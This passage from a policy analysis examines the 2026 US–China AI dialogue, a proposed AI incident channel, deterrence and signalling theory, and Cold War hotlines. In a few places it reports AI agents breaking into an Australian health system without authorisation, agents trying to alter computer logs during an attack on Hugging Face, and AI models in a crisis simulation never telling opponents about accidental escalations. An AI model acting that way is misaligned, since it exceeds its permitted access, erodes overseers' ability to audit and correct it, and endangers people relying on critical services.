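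This is much more specific than exchanging views on risks and benefits. Comparing test methods would require people who run tests and a decision about what they may show a rival. But Bessent was describing only what his own government expected, and the Chinese text from September does not mention testing. China could keep its word either by accepting the whole programme as a discussion of "risks" or by attending and discussing "benefits" instead.

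Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, their third meeting of the year. The two governments' accounts of the AI discussion overlap only a little. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account. Bessent gave the fullest American account in a CNBC interview the day after the meeting, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

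| Point | Bessent, November 20 | Chinese readout, November 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Television interview | Published text |
| Who made the commitment | "President Trump and President Xi agreed" | Xi stated it; no reply from Trump on AI |
| What it covers | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| What it requires | Humans "always be involved"; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Communication on safety risks, so that AI "always remains under human control" |

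The Chinese readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", the label the two governments have used for their relationship since May. The sentence on human control of AI appears separately, as Xi's statement of what the two countries should do. Beijing could have listed it under the agreement if it wanted to present it as a shared commitment.

Xi's formula is also broader than Bessent's. It covers all civilian and military AI, but it is so general that no one could tell when a government had broken it. Bessent's covers a specific activity, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". For example, an officer who approves a machine's list of targets every few seconds is involved in each decision but may not control any of them.

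Bessent described the promise in more than one way during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version is very narrow, because governments already decide for themselves whether to start a major operation, and it leaves out everything that happens once fighting has begun. He may have been speaking loosely, and the presidents may not have discussed the difference.

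According to VOA, no written statement after the Shenzhen talks contained the military pledge. Its omission from only one document would prove little, as the two Chinese accounts of Lima showed. China has not contradicted Bessent, and his account of the conversation may well be accurate, but it does not establish that the Chinese government considers itself bound.

China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or widen a war. Officials would need such scenarios to write a useful rule.

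The presidents did put one military principle in writing that day. With Vladimir Putin, they issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and they agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The leaders were reaffirming an old statement, which needed less negotiation than a new one on AI would have, and perhaps nobody had prepared a statement on AI.

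KJZZ described Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" on November 20 as a new position for him, since he had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. It linked the timing to growing technology outages in the United States, after which Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director. Global Times' report of his press conference presented the agreement as a remark that the two countries "could work together" on safeguards. The newspaper quoted Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, who thought that Washington wanted both countries to manage the risks while the United States kept its technological advantage.

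Some analysts saw little value in this. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen said Xi's aim had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". On that view, a dialogue without obligations suits Beijing. But the United States also wrote the September text and did not ask for obligations in it either.

### The record on military AI declarations

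Both countries had earlier chances to endorse a commitment on human involvement in military AI, mainly at a series of international conferences called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the Seoul conference in September 2024, the United States was among about sixty countries that endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which called for appropriate human involvement in military uses of AI. China attended but did not endorse it. When the conference met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed its declaration.

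Nine months later, if Bessent is right, their presidents accepted much the same principle in conversation. Perhaps the two governments had objected to the forum more than to the idea, as China may have done before Lima. Trump opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation". An unwritten promise with no definitions may also have been easier to give than a signature. A written sentence from both governments, even one as short as Lima's, would help settle the matter, but the REAIM record is a reason not to assume one is coming.

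### After Shenzhen

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange by the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed a round for November 27, again within the trade mechanism, and that their teams had met several times online and in person to settle the agenda, participants and topics.

It is unclear whether that round took place, who attended or what they said. It is also unclear what would count as the next round, because Washington could treat the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Bessent had said in September that officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen, and on November 10 he said that the meeting there would advance the dialogue. The Chinese readout of the presidents' meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, so it does not show whether the channel was working by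 then. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that day that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Officials expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. It is also unclear whether that summit added anything on AI.

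The commitments with the firmest record all date from the Washington visit:

| Date (2026) | Commitment | Written or oral | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25–26 | A dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" | Written, in two separate texts | Both, under different names |
| September 25–26 | Next exchange "by" (US) or "in" (China) November | Written, in two separate texts | Both, with that difference |
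| September 25–26 | "A bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents | Written, in two separate texts | Both |
| September 25–26 | Use of the term "super intelligence" | Written, in the American text | United States; China "respects" the American wording |
| November 10 | Exchange of "best practices" for testing models before release | Prepared speech | United States, as an expectation |
| November 19 | AI "always remains under human control" | Written, in the Chinese readout | China, as Xi's own statement |
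| November 20 | Humans "always be involved" in military decisions | Oral | United States |
| November 20 | "Joint guardrails", with no details | Oral | United States |

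## Why would rivals need a formal channel to avoid misunderstanding?

In the September texts, the two governments commit to a channel for AI incidents but do not explain what misunderstanding it should prevent. The usual fear is that one country will mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. Social scientists have studied that problem since the early years of nuclear weapons, and their findings only partly support the channel. Enemies often share an interest in avoiding war, but a government also has good reason to doubt an enemy's explanation of something that looks like an attack.

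### Enemies with an interest in common

The economist and nuclear strategist Schelling (1960) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "accidents do not cause war" but "decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen or a disobedient officer leads to war only if somebody decides to answer with force, so governments can try to influence that decision as well as prevent accidents. They can give the decision-maker more time and better information, and change what he expects to happen if he waits.

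Waiting is hard when striking first brings a large advantage, because each side fears losing its weapons before it can use them and knows that the other has the same fear. If a government can safely wait an hour, it can use that time to find out what happened. Schelling concluded that a force could have more accidents and still make accidental war less likely. For example, bombers on constant patrol might have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but a surprise attack cannot destroy them all, so the government has less need to react quickly.

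He saw two uses for communication. A government could tell its enemy that an accident had happened and ask it "to sit still until the dust settles", which might alarm the enemy less than having to guess what had happened. If a scare had put both forces on high alert, neither government would want to stand down first, so they would need a quick way to agree to do so together. Public discussion of the AI channel has focused on giving notice of accidents, but agreeing to stand down could matter as much if both governments had readied their cyber forces after an incident.

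Rivals don't need to trust each other to use a formal channel. Schelling wrote in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, that their common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and that pretending to trust each other might even get in the way. Ancient rulers exchanged hostages, and sometimes spies, so that authentic information would get through. Schelling and Morton Halperin based their book *Strategy and Arms Control* on the same idea. They defined arms control by the possibility of "cooperation even between potential enemies", in a passage the political scientist Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. By that definition, a communication channel is arms control even if neither side gives up any weapons.

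### The security dilemma, and its limits

Mistakes are more dangerous between states that already fear each other, and states can frighten each other without meaning to. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard definition of the security dilemma: many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. The British saw Germany's new fleet as a threat but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany. Similarly, a government can use an AI model that finds software flaws to repair its own hospitals' systems, but the same model can find a way into someone else's.

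The dilemma is worse for a state that has more to lose by being wrong. Jervis argued that a state that could survive being cheated need not act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria had strong neighbours on every side and had to respond to every disturbance. A country whose hospitals can go back to paper records for a week is in a position like Britain's, because its government has time to take a call and check what it hears. Good backups might therefore do as much as the channel to prevent a mistaken retaliation, and a country can set them up without anyone else's consent.

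According to what Jervis calls the spiral model, wars come from fear and misreading, as many people think happened in 1914, and the remedy is reassurance. According to deterrence theory, by contrast, wars come from aggressors who meet too little resistance, as in 1939, and reassurance can make things worse. Much of the disagreement in Washington about talking to China is over which of these descriptions fits.

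A person who thinks China is an aggressor can still favour a channel, but has reason to expect less from it. Jervis notes that even a highly aggressive state can stumble into a war it does not want, because each side fears a surprise attack by the other. Jervis also criticised Schelling and Halperin for stressing the danger of a first strike without comparing it with other causes of war. The case for an AI channel lacks a similar comparison, since nobody has shown that war is more likely to start from a mistaken AI incident than from a deliberate move against Taiwan.

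### Why a rival's word is worth so little

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why simply telling each other the truth often fails, even when both governments want to avoid a mistake.

Fearon began with the cost of war. Suppose two states dispute $100 and fighting would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect $30 from a war, so both do better by splitting the money equally. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 and will accept nothing less, and $100 is not enough to satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know about their own strength, but Fearon argued that each has a reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

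He then changed his model so that one state may declare what it would fight for before the other decides how much to take. If the first state loses nothing by making the declaration, the other acts as though it had never heard it, except in cases where the other state chooses at random. This is because every state would use any words that made the other side take less, whether or not it meant to fight, so the listener would learn nothing from them.

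Game theorists call a message of this kind cheap talk. How much it can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender and receiver with identical interests can tell each other everything, but if their interests are exactly opposed, they can communicate nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) covers the cases in between, where the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer the two sides' interests are, the narrower these ranges can be.

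A simple version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the seriousness of an incident lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Country B wants to respond in proportion, and country A always wants a response 0.1 milder than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. A can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would gain by understating it. But it can credibly report "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". B would respond at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. If the seriousness is exactly 0.7, A wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Below 0.7 A prefers the milder response and above 0.7 the stronger one, so it has nothing to gain by reporting the wrong category. If A wanted a response 0.25 milder, it couldn't credibly report even the category. If an incident channel works like this model,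 a rival may believe a report on a scale with two or three levels when it would not believe a precise account of the damage.

A call about an accident is more promising than the announcements in Fearon's model, where the sender wants to seem tough whatever the truth is. After a real accident, the caller wants to tell the truth and the other side wants to know it. The difficulty is that a deliberate attacker would also want to call the attack an accident.

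Fearon identified two ways around the problem. A message can be credible if sending it involves a sacrifice or risk that a liar would be less willing to accept, as when a government mobilises troops or stakes its reputation in public. He warned that such signals can themselves raise the risk of war, so mobilising is a poor way to reassure a rival. Repetition can also help, because a state that expects to send many similar messages has a reputation to lose. A government that has reported ten small incidents accurately, for example, would put that reputation at risk by lying about the eleventh. This is the best theoretical support for establishing what Kelly and colleagues call "a habit of talking" before the first crisis.

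Even perfect communication would not remove every cause of war. Fearon's other main cause is the commitment problem, in which two states may know each other's intentions today but cannot bind themselves for the future. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of his causes to AI and puts more weight on commitment. It describes a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. An accurate message about a recent incident will not reassure a government that fears what its rival will do with such a system in five years.

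### What AI adds

Governments have long had to explain acts they did not order. Jervis recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer had an American spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. Moscow could at least find the officer and ask him why. With an AI agent, the government may not know anything has happened. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian health system in June 2026, but the company discovered this only in August and told Australia in September, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026).

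Channel 4 News asked two specialists what would happen if the next case involved the United States and China. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a think tank, said each side needed a way to convince the other that its AI agents had acted on their own and that it was not deliberately hacking critical infrastructure. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worried that people could not tell a fault in a model from a deliberate act, and thought low trust made this more dangerous.

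B has to find out whose system did the damage and whether anybody told it to. Investigators in B may answer the first question from traces on their own networks. The evidence for the second, such as the agent's instructions and the records of the people who ran it, is mostly in A. This evidence is private information in Fearon's sense, and A can choose what to show.

AI could also make the first question harder to answer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear attack, where the attacker is unlikely to stay hidden because satellites detect launches and laboratories analyse debris. AI-generated disinformation could point investigators towards the wrong country, and a third party might stage an attack for that purpose. A would then have to use the channel to deny responsibility, which is harder to support than an admission because A would have to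 show that none of its systems was involved.

Speed is a more familiar worry. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the fear that one side's automated system will respond to a provocation, the other side's system will respond in turn, and the exchange will move too fast for a human to stop. A telephone call is no use once this has started. It helps only if the two governments have kept a person, and some time, between detecting an attack and responding to it. Schelling made the same argument about bombers.

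The likelihood of such an escalation is a matter of judgment. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars could draw in the great powers, calls it "somewhat likely" that AI will increase escalation in the near term, partly by shortening the time for decisions. It also predicts that false information will hinder crisis management. But it leaves open the important counterarguments that AI may improve early warning and that the superpowers stepped back from several dangerous moments in the Cold War. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that governments should agree on ways to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons. It adds no new evidence about the risk, but the order it proposes makes sense because nobody can negotiate a procedure in the middle of an exchange between machines.

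Sometimes the mistake is made entirely by the side receiving the information. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) cites a CNN investigation, which reported that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. China could not have reported an incident, because nothing had happened on its side, so a channel that carried only notices would not have caught the error. American officers would have had to ask China about the cargo, and they might well have refused, because asking would have warned the ship's government that they were coming.

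Finally, neither government knows much about what the other's AI systems can do, and what it does know goes out of date within months. As a result, each may disbelieve the other's explanation of an incident. If Chinese officials believe that American agents never act outside their instructions, a claim that one did so will sound like a lie. If they think the agents are too weak to break into a hospital's computers, they will suspect human hackers. Comparing test results before an incident could correct both errors. But test results can also reveal a weapon or a weakness, so each side has a reason to withhold the most useful ones.

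### An invented example

A calculation makes it easier to see when a call would help. Everything in it, including the numbers, is invented.

An AI agent from country A disables a hospital network in country B. B's officials put the chance that A did it on purpose at 0.3. If B ignores a real attack, it loses 8 units, because A will try again. If it retaliates for an accident, it loses 2, because it has started a needless quarrel. It loses nothing if it retaliates for a real attack or ignores an accident. When the chance of an attack is *p*, B's expected loss is 8*p* if it ignores the incident and 2(1 − *p*) if it retaliates. The two are equal at *p* = 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. Above 0.2, retaliating has the lower expected loss, so at 0.3 B retaliates.

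Now A calls to say it was an accident. Suppose 90% of honest parties would make that call, and so would 60% of attackers. Out of 100 such incidents, 70 are accidents, and 63 of those bring a call. The other 30 are attacks, and 18 of those bring a call. B receives 81 calls in total, so the chance of an attack after a call is 18/81, or about 0.22. That is lower than the 0.30 before the call, but B still retaliates.

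| What B hears | Chance that it was an attack | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because no channel exists | 0.30 | Retaliates |
| A call that 60% of attackers would also make | 0.22 | Retaliates |
| A call with evidence that an attacker could supply 10% of the time | 0.05 | Holds back |
| Silence, when 60% of attackers and 90% of honest parties would have called | 0.63 | Retaliates |
| A call that attackers make as often as honest parties | 0.30 | Retaliates |

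If attackers could supply evidence only 10% of the time, and honest parties could supply it 90% of the time, B would receive 63 honest calls backed by evidence and 3 false ones. The chance of an attack after such a call falls to 3/66, or about 0.05, so B holds back. Its average loss per incident drops from 1.4 to 0.38. The bare call didn't reduce the loss because it never changed what B did.

The evidence need not be perfect. With these numbers, B would hold back as long as fewer than about 52% of attackers could send a convincing message. A call without evidence can also help. If B had initially put the probability of attack at 0.25, the same call would have lowered it below 0.2 and prevented the retaliation. Such a call can change B's decision when it is already close, but not when B is fairly sure it is under attack.

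Even that modest effect may not last. If B starts to hold back after every call, attackers will learn to call too. Once they call as often as honest parties do, the chance of an attack after a call is 0.3 again, and the call is as worthless as Fearon's announcement. Evidence avoids this problem only if it is hard to fake. Computer logs, for example, are weak evidence if the agent could alter them, as agents tried to do during the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

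Governments most easily overlook the effect of silence in this example. Before the channel existed, B would have learned nothing from the lack of a call. Now it expects one, and if none comes, its estimate of the chance of an attack rises to 12/19, or 0.63. B was going to retaliate anyway in the main example. But if its initial estimate had been only 0.15, it would not have retaliated without a channel, whereas with one, A's silence would raise the estimate to 0.41 and lead B to retaliate.

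If B has judged A's habits correctly, this is still the best B can do, although a few honest parties suffer for it. The greater danger is that B has misjudged them. A's government might have stayed silent because nobody there had noticed the incident, as happened at OpenAI in June. If only half of honest parties would find out in time to call, B should lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from 0.15 to 0.12 after a silence and stay calm. If B still assumed 90%, it would retaliate against a government that had no idea what it was being punished for. The two governments therefore need to tell each other how quickly they expect to detect incidents on their own side before they rely on a channel. An early message that A has seen something and is checking could also help.

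A government might also keep quiet on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises in which AI models played the leaders of rival states. In 18 of the games, at least one move escalated the conflict by accident. The model responsible was informed and prompted to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Opponents tended to interpret the accidents as aggression. The study suggests that the models may have considered ambiguity useful, or may just have been bad at this kind of communication. The games are weak evidence about how officials would behave, because officials could lose their careers and cities in a real crisis. The result is more relevant to a government that lets such a model advise it in a crisis.

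### Why an official channel?

Governments can already talk through embassies and by phone, and companies can speak for themselves, but a rival government may doubt a company's explanation. When Australia's prime minister called Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to complain about the health system, Altman told him that the agents "took actions we did not intend", Channel 4 News reported. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If Beijing heard the same explanation from Altman, it would have to wonder whether Washington agreed with him or had told him to say it.

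An official channel deals with part of this by showing which message is the government's official position. Schelling observed that a government speaks "with many voices", through officials, legislators, leaks and hints to reporters. After a serious AI incident, a company, several agencies and a dozen senators would all offer explanations within hours. The government would stand behind the statement it sent through the agreed contact point. That statement would also leave a record, so a government caught lying would find it hard to blame a confused spokesman.

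| Quality | Official incident channel | Unofficial talks | UN forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Officials state what their government knows and will do | Participants speak for themselves | Diplomats speak for their governments, mostly on general policy |
| Authentication | The two sides can agree on contacts and codes in advance | Participants know one another | Statements are public and on the record |
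| Continuity | Staff can be on duty at all hours, but either government can suspend the channel | Meetings can go on when official talks stop | Meetings follow a calendar that a crisis does not |
| Speed | Possibly minutes, if staff may answer without long clearance | Usually weeks or months | Usually months or years |

Authentication has become more important because AI can imitate voices and documents. A government that gets an urgent message from an unfamiliar address during a cyberattack has good reason to ignore it. Codes and contacts agreed in advance would let it confirm who sent the message, though not whether the message was true.

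Official arrangements between the two countries have a poor record of continuity. The official AI talks lapsed after Biden left office, while the unofficial digital economy dialogue carried on. A channel with permanent staff should last longer than a series of meetings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought such a channel could stay useful even in tense periods, but told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

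Schelling thought rivals could often restrain themselves without a signed agreement, each holding back only as long as the other did, so he might have questioned the need for formality. When he wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons on those terms. But he added that such understandings need simple limits that both sides can recognise, such as using no nuclear weapons at all. Outsiders cannot see whether a person ordered software to break into a hospital, so a tacit rule against doing it would be hard to maintain after the first accident unless somebody explained what happened.

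### What unofficial talks have contributed

Unofficial talks can't do this job during an incident, but their freedom to try out ideas lets them prepare for it.

The best-known series of talks on extreme risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a statement proposing "red lines" for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they called for states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification.

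The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track 2 dialogue on military AI since 2019. Its products include a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. The glossary addresses the problem that makes *anquan* so hard to translate, and officials will need something like it to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents.

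The idea of a hotline also circulated outside government for years. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop with people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Its report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposed crisis hotlines, among other measures. Before Xi's visit to Washington, American and Chinese security experts also suggested mechanisms modelled on crisis hotlines, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA und China richten KI-Hotline ein* (2026).

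No official has publicly credited any of these unofficial dialogues with the September channel. Officials may have taken the idea from the experts, since the order of events fits and people who attend such talks often advise their governments or later join them. But a hotline is also the first thing most people think of when two nuclear powers worry about accidents, and the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview gave both governments their own reason to want one. The unofficial talks probably made the proposal easier to adopt by giving officials a worked-out version, but it is impossible to tell from the public record whether the governments would have acted differently without them.

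### The United Nations, or two governments?

Beijing officially prefers a wider forum. On September 28 a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for a "fair and equitable" system, with the bilateral dialogue as an important pathway alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

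The main argument for the UN is that AI made in two countries affects people in all the others, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would give those people rules that their governments had no part in writing. Developing countries also want access to the technology, which was the subject of the resolution China led in 2024. Working through the UN suits China too. It has many partners among developing countries in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, and it can use the forum to criticise American chip restrictions.

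The Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, objected on more practical grounds that international bodies had favoured burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American officials therefore tend to see the UN route as a way for slower competitors to restrain the leader, while bilateral talks leave Washington free to decide what it gives up.

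The two positions differ much more over rules than over incidents. No government would send the details of an ongoing security breach to a body with 193 members, and China's willingness to set up the September channel suggests it accepts this. A UN forum could still usefully work on definitions or help countries that can't investigate an AI incident themselves.

Some dangers are awkward for a two-country arrangement, however, because they would spread beyond both countries. Bessent has said that future talks could cover two of them, uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The proposal that officials discussed in New York included warnings about rogue AI systems anywhere in the world, Tom's Hardware reported. Under such a system,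 China might be told if an American AI agent disabled a hospital in Kenya, but nothing in the September texts would require anyone to tell the Kenyan government.

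## Have earlier hotlines and incident agreements worked?

Governments have used hotlines and incident agreements since the 1960s, and that experience helps test the argument for an AI channel. American and Soviet arrangements carried useful messages in several crises and mostly survived bad relations. Arrangements between the United States and China have worked less well. Chinese officials have several times refused calls or cancelled talks when the two governments most needed to explain their actions to each other.

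The records of earlier hotlines and incident agreements don't prove much about whether they worked. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts only 11 known episodes in which either superpower used the hotline during the Cold War. Successes are hard to identify because nobody can know whether a war would have happened without the hotline, and the superpowers also avoided war in crises when they didn't use it. Governments also tend to set up channels when relations are already improving, as Washington and Moscow did during détente in 1972 and under Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987, so better relations may explain any later drop in incidents. A channel's record after relations worsen again is therefore more informative.

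### From eleven hours to two minutes

On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long private letter saying that Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be in Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. A messenger brought it to the American embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev* (Khrushchev, 1962). A note on another copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), records that the text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later.

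The letter was out of date by the next day, when Khrushchev publicly added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey and Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy's advisers had to work out which message represented Soviet policy while some of them pressed for air strikes. When Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, Kennedy replied before the official text had reached him, as he wrote in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962).

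Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* claims that slow messages almost forced Kennedy into war. The telegrams show that messages were delayed, but they can't show how close he came to ordering an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed a direct link in 1962, within much larger disarmament plans. After the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on the link by itself. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step". According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The agreement did not oblige the leader to reply. The Americans had argued against listing in advance the situations in which leaders might use the line, which was sensible because the link was meant for emergencies that nobody could foresee.

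The designers chose written messages over a telephone because they feared mistranslation, outbursts and hasty decisions. On June 5, 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Soviet premier Aleksey Kosygin sent what the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* calls the first substantive message. It arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m. President Johnson's answer left at 8:57 and reached Moscow two minutes later, according to the archival note on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967). Preparing the reply took nearly all of that hour.

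### What leaders used the line for

The two leaders exchanged 19 messages in six days, and the Americans also used the line to resend a telegram from their secretary of state. Some messages clarified American fleet movements that Moscow might have thought hostile, which is the purpose given in the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Simon and Simon's study of the Soviet side found a wider range of uses.

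| Date (1967) | Message | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Kosygin calls for an end to the fighting and asks Washington to press Israel | Little, since nothing in the message was too urgent for ordinary channels |
| June 6 | Johnson objects to Soviet press reports that American forces had joined the war | Moscow checks with its own ships, and the reports stop |
| June 8 | Johnson tells Kosygin about the attack on an American ship, the *Liberty* | Kosygin passes the news to Egypt and tells Johnson that he has |
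| June 10 | Kosygin threatens to act, "including military" means, unless Israel stops | The leaders exchange six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting ends |

The *Liberty* message is the closest to what supporters of an AI channel have in mind. Israeli forces had attacked the American intelligence ship, which Israel said was a mistake, and American aircraft were heading to it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken those aircraft for an American intervention. Kosygin first learned of the attack from Johnson's message, and the American openness impressed the Soviet leadership.

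Johnson's complaint of June 6, 1967 worked because Kosygin could check it. Johnson told him "you know where our carriers are", and the Soviets had ships in the Mediterranean that could confirm it. But Kosygin never told Johnson what those ships had reported, so American diplomats went on rebutting a charge that Moscow had dropped. An American president who denied ordering an AI agent into a Chinese hospital's network could not invite Beijing to check in the same way, because most of the evidence would be in the United States.

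Neither government used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, although tension was rising and the Soviet leadership had provoked the crisis by giving Egypt false reports of an Israeli troop build-up. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's first message before the fighting started and meant it as a diversion. Their evidence is circumstantial; for example, the message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. But the hotline had no safeguard against such a use. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2024) similarly warns that a hotline can carry threats and false information as easily as reassurance.

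On June 10 the threat passed without a clash, which Simon and Simon attribute mainly to American restraint. They also point out a drawback of the speed of the leaders' exchange. A Soviet intelligence officer had been told to find out informally how Washington would respond if Moscow intervened, but he met his American contact for lunch only after the exchange had ended. If the exchange had gone badly, the Soviet leadership would have decided whether to intervene without knowing the answer.

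The officials below the leaders were also too slow. The Soviet leadership's June 6 message went out ten hours after the leadership had decided on it. Moscow was so far behind the ceasefire talks in New York that a deputy foreign minister finally called the Soviet mission there on an open line. In both Washington and Beijing, several agencies would have a say in a reply about an AI incident, so a fast link alone would not guarantee that the reply came quickly.

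On October 23, 1973, during the next Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to protest that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973). The message reached Washington at 12:36 p.m., and President Nixon replied 34 minutes later. The following night, in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and said he might otherwise have to consider acting alone. This second letter has no hotline marking and is filed with the records of Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's dealings with the Soviet ambassador, so it probably came through the embassy.

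American forces went on alert around the world. "Words were not making our point", Nixon wrote later. On October 27 he used the hotline to explain the American reaction, quoting Brezhnev's threat back to him (*Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*). The quotation has "promptly" where the American copy of Brezhnev's letter has "jointly", a worrying error in a message between nuclear powers. A faster or clearer link would probably not have prevented the alert, because Washington had understood that Brezhnev was making a threat.

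Some leaders may want a hotline for prestige. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (Egilsson, 2003) argues that since 1962, prestige has increasingly outweighed usefulness in a crisis. Electrospaces (2012) reports that Spain's prime minister had a special line to the White House during the presidency of George W. Bush, although nobody feared an accidental war between the two allies. Announcing a channel at a summit is therefore weak evidence that either government expects to use it.

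### Rules for ships and a duty desk for missiles

Leaders rarely use hotlines, but the American and Soviet navies met every day. In the 1960s, their ships bumped into each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs wrote the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 in two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to practical discussions held away from political attention.

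According to FAS, ships had to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes, and surveillance vessels had to keep a safe distance. The navies also agreed to meet every year to review what had happened.

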